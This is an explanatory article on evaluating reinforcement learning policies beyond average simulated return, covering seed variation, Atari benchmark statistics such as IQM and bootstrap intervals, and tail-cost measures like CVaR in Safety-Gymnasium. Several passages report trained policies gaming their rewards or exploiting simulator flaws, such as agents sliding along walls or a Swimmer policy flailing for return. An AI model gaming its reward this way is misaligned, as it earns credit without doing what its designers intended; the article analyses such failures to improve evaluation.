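# Evaluating reinforcement learning policies beyond average simulated return

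## What a policy's average simulated return measures and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program learns a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the program observes. Policies play board games, steer robots and recommend drug doses, and people need to know how good a policy is before they rely on it. The usual method is to run the policy repeatedly in a simulator, score each run and average the scores. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper*, the testing function of a common open-source library, averages ten runs by default.

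*Beyond Expected Return*, by Flageat, Lim and Cully, uses the example of a robot that cooks breakfast. The state is the situation in the kitchen at one moment, including where the pan is, how hot it is and how many eggs remain. An action is something the robot can do next, such as turning down the heat. After each action, the robot receives a reward, a number the designers chose to express how well things are going. A cooked egg on the plate might earn ten points and a burnt one might lose fifty. An episode is one complete breakfast, and its return is the total reward the robot receives during it. The simulator is a program that stands in for the kitchen. Given a state and an action, it uses simplified physics to compute what would happen next and what the robot's sensors would report. Simulation uses no real food, and a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once.

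### Estimating the value of a policy

The same policy does not earn the same return every morning. Eggs differ, sensors are noisy, and some policies choose partly at random. The return is therefore a random quantity, and the value of a policy π is its expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (with γ = 1 they count in full). The expectation is taken over the starting state, the policy's choices and the chance events in the environment. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, call maximising this expectation a risk-neutral objective because it depends only on the mean of the returns, not their spread.

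In most simulators, evaluators cannot calculate J(π) exactly, so they estimate it by running n independent episodes and averaging the returns, G₁ to Gₙ. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals J(π) on average. If single returns have standard deviation σ, the sum of n of them has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. The square root of this variance, σ/√n, is the standard error, which measures the estimate's typical error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

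For this reason, careful studies run many episodes. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) ran every policy from the same 500 starting states to closely estimate its true value. Using the same starting states also makes comparisons more precise, since an easy or hard start affects both policies alike.

### A policy and the algorithm that trained it

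One average return cannot measure both how good a trained policy is and how good the algorithm that trained it is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a single agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with fixed settings to the rat's subspecies. An evaluator can judge the policy by freezing it and running many episodes. Judging the algorithm requires training many agents from scratch, each with a new seed (the number that fixes the randomness of a run), because even a million episodes with one policy are a sample of only one agent.

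*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines separate measures for variation across training runs and variation across episodes of a fixed policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses both kinds of measure. The variation across training runs can be very large. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO, a standard algorithm, 100 times on a pendulum swing-up task, and about 30% of the runs failed. The range that papers often report, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, was too narrow to include any of the failed runs.

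Someone who can train ten policies and keep the best may not mind a 30% failure rate. But the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so the chosen policy needs to be tested again on new episodes. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, reports that the policy with the best single test run during training was not necessarily the best under longer testing. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that common rules for choosing which policy to report, such as taking the last one, can select a policy much worse than the best one in the run.

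Tuning also makes an algorithm harder to judge. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) gives the extreme case of an "algorithm" whose adjustable settings include every parameter of the policy. Once tuning has found a perfect policy, the algorithm scores perfectly without learning anything, so a fair test of an algorithm has to count the work of tuning it.

### Two policies with the same mean

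Suppose policy A scores 90 in every episode. Policy B scores 100 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −900 in the other. B's expected return is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−900) = 99 − 9 = 90, the same as A's.

Suppose an evaluator runs each policy for twenty episodes. A averages 90. B has a 0.99²⁰ probability, about 82%, of completing all twenty without a failure, in which case it averages 100 and the evaluator prefers it. In another 17% of tests, B fails once and averages 50. B's average over twenty episodes can never equal its true mean of 90, because it is 100 with no failures and drops by 50 with each one.

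The estimated standard error can be zero even when the true standard error is large. B's true σ is about 99.5, so the true standard error over twenty episodes is about 22 points. But the evaluator does not know σ and has to estimate it from the same twenty scores. If all of them are 100, the estimated σ and standard error are both zero. With Stable-Baselines3's default of ten episodes, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The evaluator needs 299 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 9,900 to reduce the true standard error to one point.

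### Four ways the average can mislead

The average simulated return can be misleading because it comes from too few episodes, the mean hides a spread of outcomes, the simulator differs from the real world, or the reward differs from what people want. Simulating more episodes fixes only the first of these problems.

An average over too few runs can miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of the DQN algorithm's training runs ended very badly in PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. A sample of ten runs includes none of these failures about 60% of the time, which leads the experimenter to overestimate the mean and underestimate the variation. About thirty runs were enough to correct the estimate. Much rarer failures require much longer tests. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at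 least 1/ε episodes. After 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid, whose only task was to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would have had roughly a 91% chance of showing no fall.

With unlimited episodes, A and B would both average exactly 90. That average is correct, but it hides the spread in returns, including the disasters. Flageat and colleagues illustrate this with two breakfast robots that have equal expected returns. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs on the other days, about once a week. The other serves a decent breakfast every day, and most households would probably choose it.

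Reporting the spread of returns alongside the average can help, but not every measure of spread is suitable. The standard error is unsuitable because it shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate, while the spread of returns stays the same. Flageat and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the returns from their own median. They chose it because a few odd episodes barely affect it, but for the same reason it cannot detect a rare catastrophe. B's median return is 100 and more than half of its returns are exactly 100, so its penalty is zero however large the multiple. The method suits policies whose returns vary widely from day to day. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the width of the distribution and the badness of its lower tail separately.

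König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show that a high average return does not guarantee that a policy will succeed from every starting state. They took six policies for CartPole, the benchmark version of the pole-balancing task, all with nearly the maximum return, and tried to prove that each would keep the pole up and the cart on its track for 200 steps. They could not prove it for any of the six. Their method can raise false alarms, but for two of the policies they also found episodes that failed. One of these policies failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, and a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start. CartPole's reward does reflect these failures, because it gives a point for every step until the failure, but they are too rare to noticeably change the average.

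Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of a policy's value in the simulator, which can differ from its value in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the size of this difference, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, as the policy's performance gap. Simulators treat flexible parts as rigid, simplify friction and contact, and seldom model the drop in battery voltage under load. These errors do not cancel out like random noise, because training favors whatever earns reward, including behavior that exploits mistakes in the simulated physics.

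*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) tested nine navigation models both in a simulator and on a real robot, and found a correlation of only 0.18 between simulated and real success. Picking a model by its simulated success would therefore have been little better than picking at random. One cause was that the simulator let agents slide along walls they hit, which they had learned to use as a shortcut, whereas the real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact. Making a simulator more realistic does not always improve transfer. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites work suggesting that a less detailed simulator can produce policies that transfer better, but still recommends tests on physical robots.

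A policy can earn a high average return without doing what people want if the reward measures something else. A breakfast robot that earns points for eggs on the plate can get a perfect score for serving cold eggs. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that inserts a part to the right depth, which the simulator records as a success, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Better physics does not help if the reward depends only on depth. The remedy is to compare the episodes counted as successes with physical outcomes, then rewrite the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a similar check as an exercise on computer networks, in which readers correlate the reward with latency and packet loss. A good reward should rise as these fall, because operators want both to be low.

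### When the mean is the right measure

The mean is still the right measure for decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and interchangeable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a platform that uses a policy to decide whether to send a user a notification. A bad choice does little harm, another choice follows soon after, and a useful message to one user makes up for an annoying one to another, so the total return is what matters. Over N independent episodes, the total is close to N × J(π), with a typical deviation of σ√N, which shrinks relative to the total as N grows. If the points in the earlier example were cents, 10,000 episodes would earn exactly 900,000 cents under policy A and 900,000 give or take about 10,000 under policy B, a difference that hardly any business would pay much to remove.

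The argument fails if the −900 represents a kitchen fire, since there may be no next episode. It also fails if one patient bears the loss and others get the gains, or if the episodes are not independent, as when a single fault affects every copy of the policy on the same day.

The mean can be defended on the grounds that if −900 really expresses how bad the failure is, then A and B are equally good, and anyone who prefers A has shown only that the reward was wrong. Uesato and colleagues apply this reasoning to a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million faultless miles. The company can then use the mean alone to reject any car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles. The argument is valid, but it requires a penalty for the disaster that the people affected would accept, and enough driving to measure so small a probability. Often neither is available.

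Other kinds of evaluation measure different things. Off-policy evaluation uses only records of another policy's behavior to estimate the return a new policy would earn, often by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the policy that was recorded. Risk-sensitive evaluation measures how bad the worst episodes are. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, for example, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) look for policies that stay within a safety budget on average but exceed it in their worst 10% of episodes. Worst-case evaluation concerns the worst result that any condition in a stated set can produce. The set may contain starting states, as in the CartPole proofs, or different models of how the world behaves.

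## Atari and locomotion benchmarks: rankings that change with the runs

Researchers compare reinforcement learning algorithms on shared sets of simulated tasks called benchmarks. In locomotion benchmarks, a policy moves a simulated body, such as the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, by setting the forces at its joints. In Atari benchmarks, a policy plays old console games from the screen image, through an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. Researchers with a new algorithm usually train it a few times on each task, average the scores and rank it against older algorithms.

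Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how unreliable such a ranking can be. They trained TRPO, a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, one clearly better than the other. A t-test, which measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, gave p = 0.0016.

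That p-value is better read as an illustration than as an error rate, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look lopsided. The t-test also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, which are uncommon in this field. Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC, another standard algorithm, 100 times each on 59 control tasks, and a normality test rejected that assumption for about 68% of the results. Still, the problem affected much of the published work. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

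Results also depended on the code and the task. With the same settings, three public implementations of TRPO averaged returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Another algorithm, DDPG, beat TRPO on HalfCheetah by 5,037 to 1,255 but lost to it on Walker2d by 1,582 to 3,072.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on how the scores are distributed. In MountainCar, a car has to rock its way out of a valley. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent learning algorithms, reports that each training run either solves the task, scoring about −130, or fails, scoring exactly −200. In an early test of one invented algorithm, two of three seeds failed and the average was −178.6. With ten seeds, two failed and the average was −144.9. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one three-seed test in ten will include two or more failures. The success rate,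 eight out of ten, is more informative than either average, since no run scores close to −145 or −179.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how quickly uncertainty falls as seeds are added. Averaged over its tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the mean score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three seeds, the order of the methods was still unclear. Even with ten, the interval ranged from about ±5% on the easiest tasks to ±30% on the hardest, so no single number of seeds suits every task.

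### Rerunning the Atari 100k methods

The Atari 100k benchmark tests how well an algorithm learns from little experience. It has 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each, equivalent to just under two hours of play (Castro, 2025, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*). Because the games use very different scoring scales, researchers normalize each score so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human.

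*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that most papers on the Atari 100k benchmark used three or five runs per game. The papers usually reported a single mean or median across games, with no measure of its uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues reran several published methods 100 times on every game, or 2,600 training runs per method. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see how much a typical published result would have varied by chance.

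Earlier papers ranked both OTR and CURL above DER, but in the reruns DER ranked above both. OTR and DER are versions of Rainbow, an older Atari algorithm, adapted to learn from little data. CURL adds a method for learning to represent the screen image.

### Four tools and one invented table

Few research groups can run each method 2,600 times, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended tools that make better use of a few runs. This table gives invented normalized scores for two algorithms, each trained twice on each of four games.

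| Game | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| B | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.0, 1.0 |
| C | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| D | 5.5, 7.5 | 0.9, 1.1 |

The mean of all eight scores is 2.00 for X and 0.70 for Y, but X is ahead only because of game D. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull inflate the mean in the same way on the real benchmark.

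To compute the usual median, researchers average the runs within each game and then take the median of those averages. X's game averages are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 6.5, so its median is 0.70, halfway between the middle two. Y's median is 0.65. The median does not reflect most of the results. X could average 0.9 or 900 on game D and its median would still be 0.70.

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of all the scores. With eight scores, the evaluator drops the lowest two and the highest two. This leaves X with 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.725, and Y with 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.85, so Y now ranks higher. Like the median, the IQM limits the influence of extreme scores, but it uses more of the data and so usually varies less between sets of runs.

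Y wins partly because the IQM discards its two failed runs, the 0.0 on game B and the 0.1 on game C. *SUN* (2026), a study of how agents explore mazes, contains a real example. One version of its method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes and the IQM discards those runs. The IQM suits a researcher interested in typical performance, but someone who can do only one training run also needs to know how often training fails.

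The stratified bootstrap estimates how much the IQM would change with different runs. For each game, it randomly draws the original number of runs from that game's own runs, allowing repeats. It is called "stratified" because it resamples within each game, which keeps every game's share of the table the same. It then calculates the IQM of the resulting table. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these IQMs form the confidence interval. In the invented example, resampling can produce IQMs from 0.45 to 0.95 for X and from 0.40 to 0.95 for Y. With two runs per game, Y's lead of 0.125 is therefore very weak evidence that Y is better.

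The bootstrap cannot make up for having very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs per game. Resampling measures how far the runs lie from their own average, which is always closer to them than the true average is. For a simple mean of three runs, this makes the standard error about 18% too small.

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores by plotting the fraction of runs that score above each threshold. Five of X's eight runs exceed 0.5, compared with six of Y's. Two of X's runs exceed 2, and none of Y's do. The curves cross, so which algorithm looks better depends on which threshold matters to the reader.

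The probability of improvement estimates how often one algorithm would beat another. For each game, the evaluator compares every run of Y with every run of X and records the fraction of comparisons that Y wins, counting ties as half a win. Y wins every comparison on game A, half on B, a quarter on C and none on D. The average is 44%, so this measure slightly favors X. It ignores the size of the wins, so X's huge scores on game D count no more than a narrow victory.

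### What a confidence interval leaves out

Researchers now use these tools widely, but often still with few runs. *MHWA* (2026) describes an agent trained with three seeds on 14 Atari games. On Atlantis, the seeds scored about 3.32 million, 1.08 million and 0.67 million points. The IQMs of the three seeds look steady, at 0.837, 0.922 and 0.844, but the bootstrap interval for the combined IQM runs from 0.736 to 1.031 because the results for individual games varied so much.

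Confidence intervals and standard errors do not show how much the runs vary, so Tanaka and Mahmood measure the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a percentage of the task's score range. They ran Rainbow and its predecessor, DQN, 100 times each on five Atari games. Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones, but the percentile gap was similar for both algorithms, averaging 14% for Rainbow and 17% for DQN.

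Those 500 runs per algorithm leave little doubt about which is better on those five games. But when Castro compared the same two algorithms on several groups of Atari games, using five seeds, the IQM and bootstrap intervals, their ranking depended heavily on the group. The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but keeps the list of games fixed, so its interval does not include the uncertainty from the choice of games.

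### 160,000 offline training runs

A much larger study measured the effects of tuning and task choice directly. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half of the datasets came from Atari games and the other half from continuous-action tasks such as locomotion, mazes and robot manipulation. Training was offline, meaning the algorithms learned from recorded episodes and never acted in the environment. The researchers then tested each policy in the simulator for 100 episodes and scaled the results so that 0 was the return of random actions and 1 was the average return in the recorded data.

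For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried about 200 combinations of settings, such as learning rate and network size. They also ran the original implementations with their authors' recommended settings, or the closest published ones. On the 49 datasets with both sets of results, tuning moved the algorithm IQL from below BCQ to above it. Tuning also helped behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons. A version that imitates only the better episodes came first on Atari.

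In 92% of the pairs, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. This figure overstates the problem for anyone who tunes carefully, because many of the settings were poor. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Most of the improvement in score came within 25 to 50 trials, but on the continuous tasks the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to stabilize.

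Omi and colleagues based their final rankings on the average score of the best quarter of settings. To check whether luck had shaped these rankings, they repeated training for selected settings with five new seeds. The scores were nearly identical, and the order of the algorithms changed little.

To test the effect of task choice, the researchers drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 continuous datasets. In about 24% of the 12-dataset subsets, the algorithm that won on all 57 did not come first. With 20 datasets, the winner still differed about 15% of the time. By searching through the subsets, the researchers found that any of three algorithms could come first, depending on which 10 to 12 datasets were included. The well-known earlier paper that introduced the Decision Transformer used 12 datasets for its continuous tasks, so a benchmark of ordinary size can produce a misleading winner.

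The researchers also grouped the datasets by whether people, scripted programs, trained policies or some combination had produced the recordings, and ranked the algorithms within each group. On average, two of these rankings agreed on the order of about 58% of the pairs of algorithms, while chance would give 50%. Rankings from random groups of the same sizes agreed on about 63%. Some groups contained only four to eight datasets, which makes their rankings noisy, but the random groups were just as small and agreed more often, which suggests that the source itself affects the rankings.

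The study provides less evidence about the choice of aggregate measure, since the researchers adopted two existing ones, the IQM and the optimality gap, and did not compare alternatives. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. An algorithm called ACT ranked first on the continuous tasks by both measures. On the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, however, IQL ranked first by IQM and ACT ranked first by optimality gap. The optimality gap counts every shortfall, including those in the lowest quarter of scores, which the IQM drops.

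### Variation within one trained policy

All of these comparisons reduce each trained policy to its average score. *Let's Play Again* (2019) was an early study of how much a single trained Atari agent's scores vary from one episode to the next.

Flageat and colleagues call a policy reproducible if it earns similar returns every time it runs in the same noisy environment. They measure the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD). If five episodes return 90, 95, 100, 105 and 140, the median is 100 and the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 40. The MAD is the median of those distances, 5. A policy's score is its average return minus α × MAD, where the user chooses α. Setting α to zero gives the ordinary average, and larger values favor consistent policies.

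One study tested four algorithms on HalfCheetah and on Ant, a four-legged robot, with noise in the starting position, actions, observations, rewards or the policy's parameters. Each combination had ten trained policies, and each policy was run for 256 episodes. Two algorithms, SAC and TD3, learn from the reward at each step. The other two were evolution strategies, which make random changes to a policy's parameters and move towards the changes that increase total reward. One of these also rewarded consistency directly.

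On Ant, the evolution strategies were far more consistent. With noisy actions, SAC had an average return of 6,752 and a MAD of 119, while the plain evolution strategy had an average of 4,349 and a MAD below 1. Flageat and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favor policies that still work after small changes, and so miss some higher-scoring ones.

The ranking reverses as α grows, but at very different values depending on the noise. With noisy actions, the plain evolution strategy overtakes SAC at an α of about 20. With noise only in the starting position, SAC averages 7,269 with a MAD of just 1.7, and the evolution strategy overtakes it only at an α of about 1,400. Few users would give up 1,400 points of return to reduce the spread by one point. Flageat and colleagues report the Ant rankings at an α of 2,000, where the evolution strategy wins in both cases. Their results support the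 general trade-off between return and spread, but the winner at such a large α is of little practical interest.

Results on HalfCheetah were mixed. With noise in the policy's parameters, the plain evolution strategy had the largest MAD of the four algorithms and SAC the smallest. The researchers also measured how consistently each policy moved, using the average contact of each foot with the ground. A robot that reaches the same return by different movements could still surprise the people around it. The evolution strategy trained for consistent returns generally moved consistently too, although its training did not reward this.

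### Better statistics in the same simulator

An obvious objection is that all these measures still describe scores in one simulator under one reward, and either can be wrong.

Henderson and colleagues found that a policy for Swimmer, a simulated body in a water-like fluid, can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve rises as if it were learning to swim. They discovered the problem by watching videos of the policy, and running more seeds would not have revealed it.

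The emulator's settings can also change the results. In games with several lives, an episode can end when the agent loses one life or only when it loses them all. Castro found that this choice had a large effect on DQN's scores, and that popular software libraries have different defaults. Many agents also train on rewards limited to between −1 and 1, so an event worth one point gives them the same reward as an event worth a thousand.

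In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested whether high Atari scores carry over to slightly different games. They altered the emulator's memory to make games simpler or change details that people hardly notice. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent normally follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. In the altered version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. A person can ignore this, but agents that rely on the paddle play worse.

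Across 17 games, every type of agent scored lower on the altered versions, although IMPALA still averaged above human level. The researchers also had 128 people practice a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play the original and an altered version. The people adapted far better than the agents, which had trained on 200 million frames.

The objection is therefore correct that a narrow interval around an Atari score is not evidence that the agent can play a slightly different version of the game. But the same statistics are useful for testing whether it can. Blüml and colleagues used the IQM and confidence intervals to show that the drops in score were larger than chance would explain. Their evaluation was more informative because it covered a wider range of games. For a physical robot, even a wide range of simulated conditions can share the same errors, so evaluators also need trials on the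 hardware.

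## Safety-Gymnasium: acceptable average cost, unacceptable worst episodes

Safe reinforcement learning trains policies to earn reward while limiting the harm they do. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* and provides simulated tasks for testing such policies. At each step, the simulator gives the robot a reward for progress on its task and, separately, a cost for anything unsafe.

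In the navigation tasks, a robot drives to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box through a cluttered space. It incurs cost by entering hazard zones and, in some tasks, by hitting pillars or knocking over fragile vases. A name such as PointGoal2 combines the robot (Point, a simple one), the task (Goal) and the difficulty level (2). In the locomotion tasks, robots such as HalfCheetah earn more reward for running faster but incur a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit.

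The usual rule is that a policy's expected total cost per episode must stay within a budget d, commonly 25. Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the policy's expected return and J_C(π) is its expected episode cost. In an episode of up to 1,000 steps, a runner may break the speed limit on an average of 25 steps.

Many algorithms, called Lagrangian methods, enforce the rule by maximizing J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ is the weight on cost. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the budget and lowers it when the average is below. On the locomotion tasks, Ji and colleagues found that the Lagrangian version of PPO had 98% less cost than ordinary PPO and 45% less reward. But the penalty depends only on average cost, so two policies with the same average receive the same penalty, even if one spreads its cost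 evenly across episodes and the other concentrates it in a few terrible ones.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Two measures describe the expensive end of the cost distribution. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that at least a fraction 1 − α of episodes do not exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

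C is the total cost of an episode, and F⁻¹(u) is the smallest cost that at least a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. The integral adds up the costs in the worst fraction α of episodes, and dividing by α gives their average. CVaR equals the mean cost when α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α approaches zero.

To estimate CVaR at 10% from 100 test episodes, an evaluator sorts the costs from lowest to highest, C₍₁₎ to C₍₁₀₀₎, and averages the last ten:

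estimated CVaR = (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10

Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within the budget of 25, but its CVaR at 10% is 100, four times the budget. The VaR at 10% is 0, because 90% of the episodes have zero cost. It would still be 0 if the ten bad episodes each had a cost of 10,000, which is the main reason to prefer CVaR.

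CVaR at 10% can be at most ten times the mean, because costs are never negative and the ten worst episodes therefore cannot have a higher total cost than all 100. A policy with a mean of exactly 25 could have a CVaR as high as 250. A CVaR within 25 is guaranteed only if the mean is 2.5 or less.

### Tail costs in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming measured both quantities for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. Three of the algorithms were Lagrangian versions of SAC, TRPO and PPO. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the cost limit into each policy update. The researchers tested each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the results over the available training runs.

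| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
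| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine rows, the mean cost also exceeded the budget of 25, so an evaluator who looked only at the mean would still have rejected those policies. The exception is CPO, with a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. Its ten worst episodes accounted for about 73% of its total cost, and the other ninety averaged about 6.

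CPO also earned little reward, with a return of 2.9 when three other algorithms reached about 25. Two other policies, both on PointPush1, had returns of about zero. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail of 76, and OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. OQ-SAC's tail is as large as its mean allows, which implies that nearly all the cost fell in the ten worst episodes. Someone who checked only the mean cost would have judged all three policies safe, but could still have rejected them for their low returns.

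The results are stronger evidence that large tails exist than for any ranking of the algorithms by tail size. One row of the table comes from a single training run and another from two, and only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms.

### Tightening the constraint

An obvious response is to penalize cost more heavily, or to penalize the tail directly. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with one seed for each configuration:

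- The first approach predicted which states the robot could stay safe from, and pursued reward only in those states.
- The second told the policy how much of its cost budget remained, and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget ran out.
- The third adjusted λ according to the tail of recent training costs instead of their average.
- The fourth predicted a whole distribution of future costs for each action and penalized the expensive end of it.

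None of them produced a policy with a safe tail. As the penalties grew, returns on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the third and fourth approaches left CVaR between 200 and 420. A robot that stops pursuing its task can still incur a large cost if it comes to rest inside a hazard zone, where every step adds to the total. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through to do its task, so penalizing hazards also discourages useful movement. They did not test this explanation.

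The locomotion tasks were much easier. OQ-SAC kept CVaR at or below 25 on every seed for HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and on four of five seeds for Walker2d; the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC incurred no cost and had an average return of 2,868. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher average return, 3,255, but its mean cost was 308 and its CVaR was 597.

Penalizing predicted tail cost, as OQ-SAC does, was not necessary for a safe tail. A version that penalized only the predicted mean cost was also safe on every seed of HalfCheetah and Hopper. Ordinary Lagrangian methods could also be safe if trained with a stricter budget than the one used in the test. With a training budget of 10, SAC-Lagrangian had a cost CVaR of zero on HalfCheetah, although its return was 1,693 and the result comes from one seed.

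The difference seems to depend on whether a policy can be both safe and successful in most episodes. A runner can meet its speed limit in every episode by running a little slower, while a navigating robot faces a new arrangement of hazards in each episode. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode and in 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with median returns of about 2,900 in those safe episodes. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high-return.

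To test this within one task, the researchers varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, return fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. The run with two hazards did not fit the pattern. Its return was −0.4 and its CVaR was 116, even though 94% of its episodes were within budget. The percentage of safe episodes is therefore a poor substitute for CVaR, because it does not measure how bad the unsafe ones are. Each setting had only one seed, so the trend across hazard counts may partly reflect luck in training.

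### How often the mean and the tail disagree

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how common the problem is. The experiments cover seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, or 175 trained policies. Of these, 18 (about one in ten) met the budget on average but exceeded it in CVaR. Some of the methods constrained only the mean, while others tried to reduce the tail.

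That rate depends heavily on how the researchers defined cost. They replaced the benchmark's own costs with a small cost for large actions, plus an occasional spike when the numbers describing the robot's situation become unusually large. They added the spikes to make rare, high costs possible, and they describe the result as a stress test rather than a model of physical danger.

Hou and colleagues also ran each policy for only 20 episodes. Their CVaR at 95% covers the worst 5% of episodes, so each CVaR is the cost of the single worst episode. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has about a 36% chance of completing 20 without a failure. The figure of 18 could therefore miss some policies with bad tails and include others that had one unlucky episode.

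### Variance, entropic risk and spectral risk

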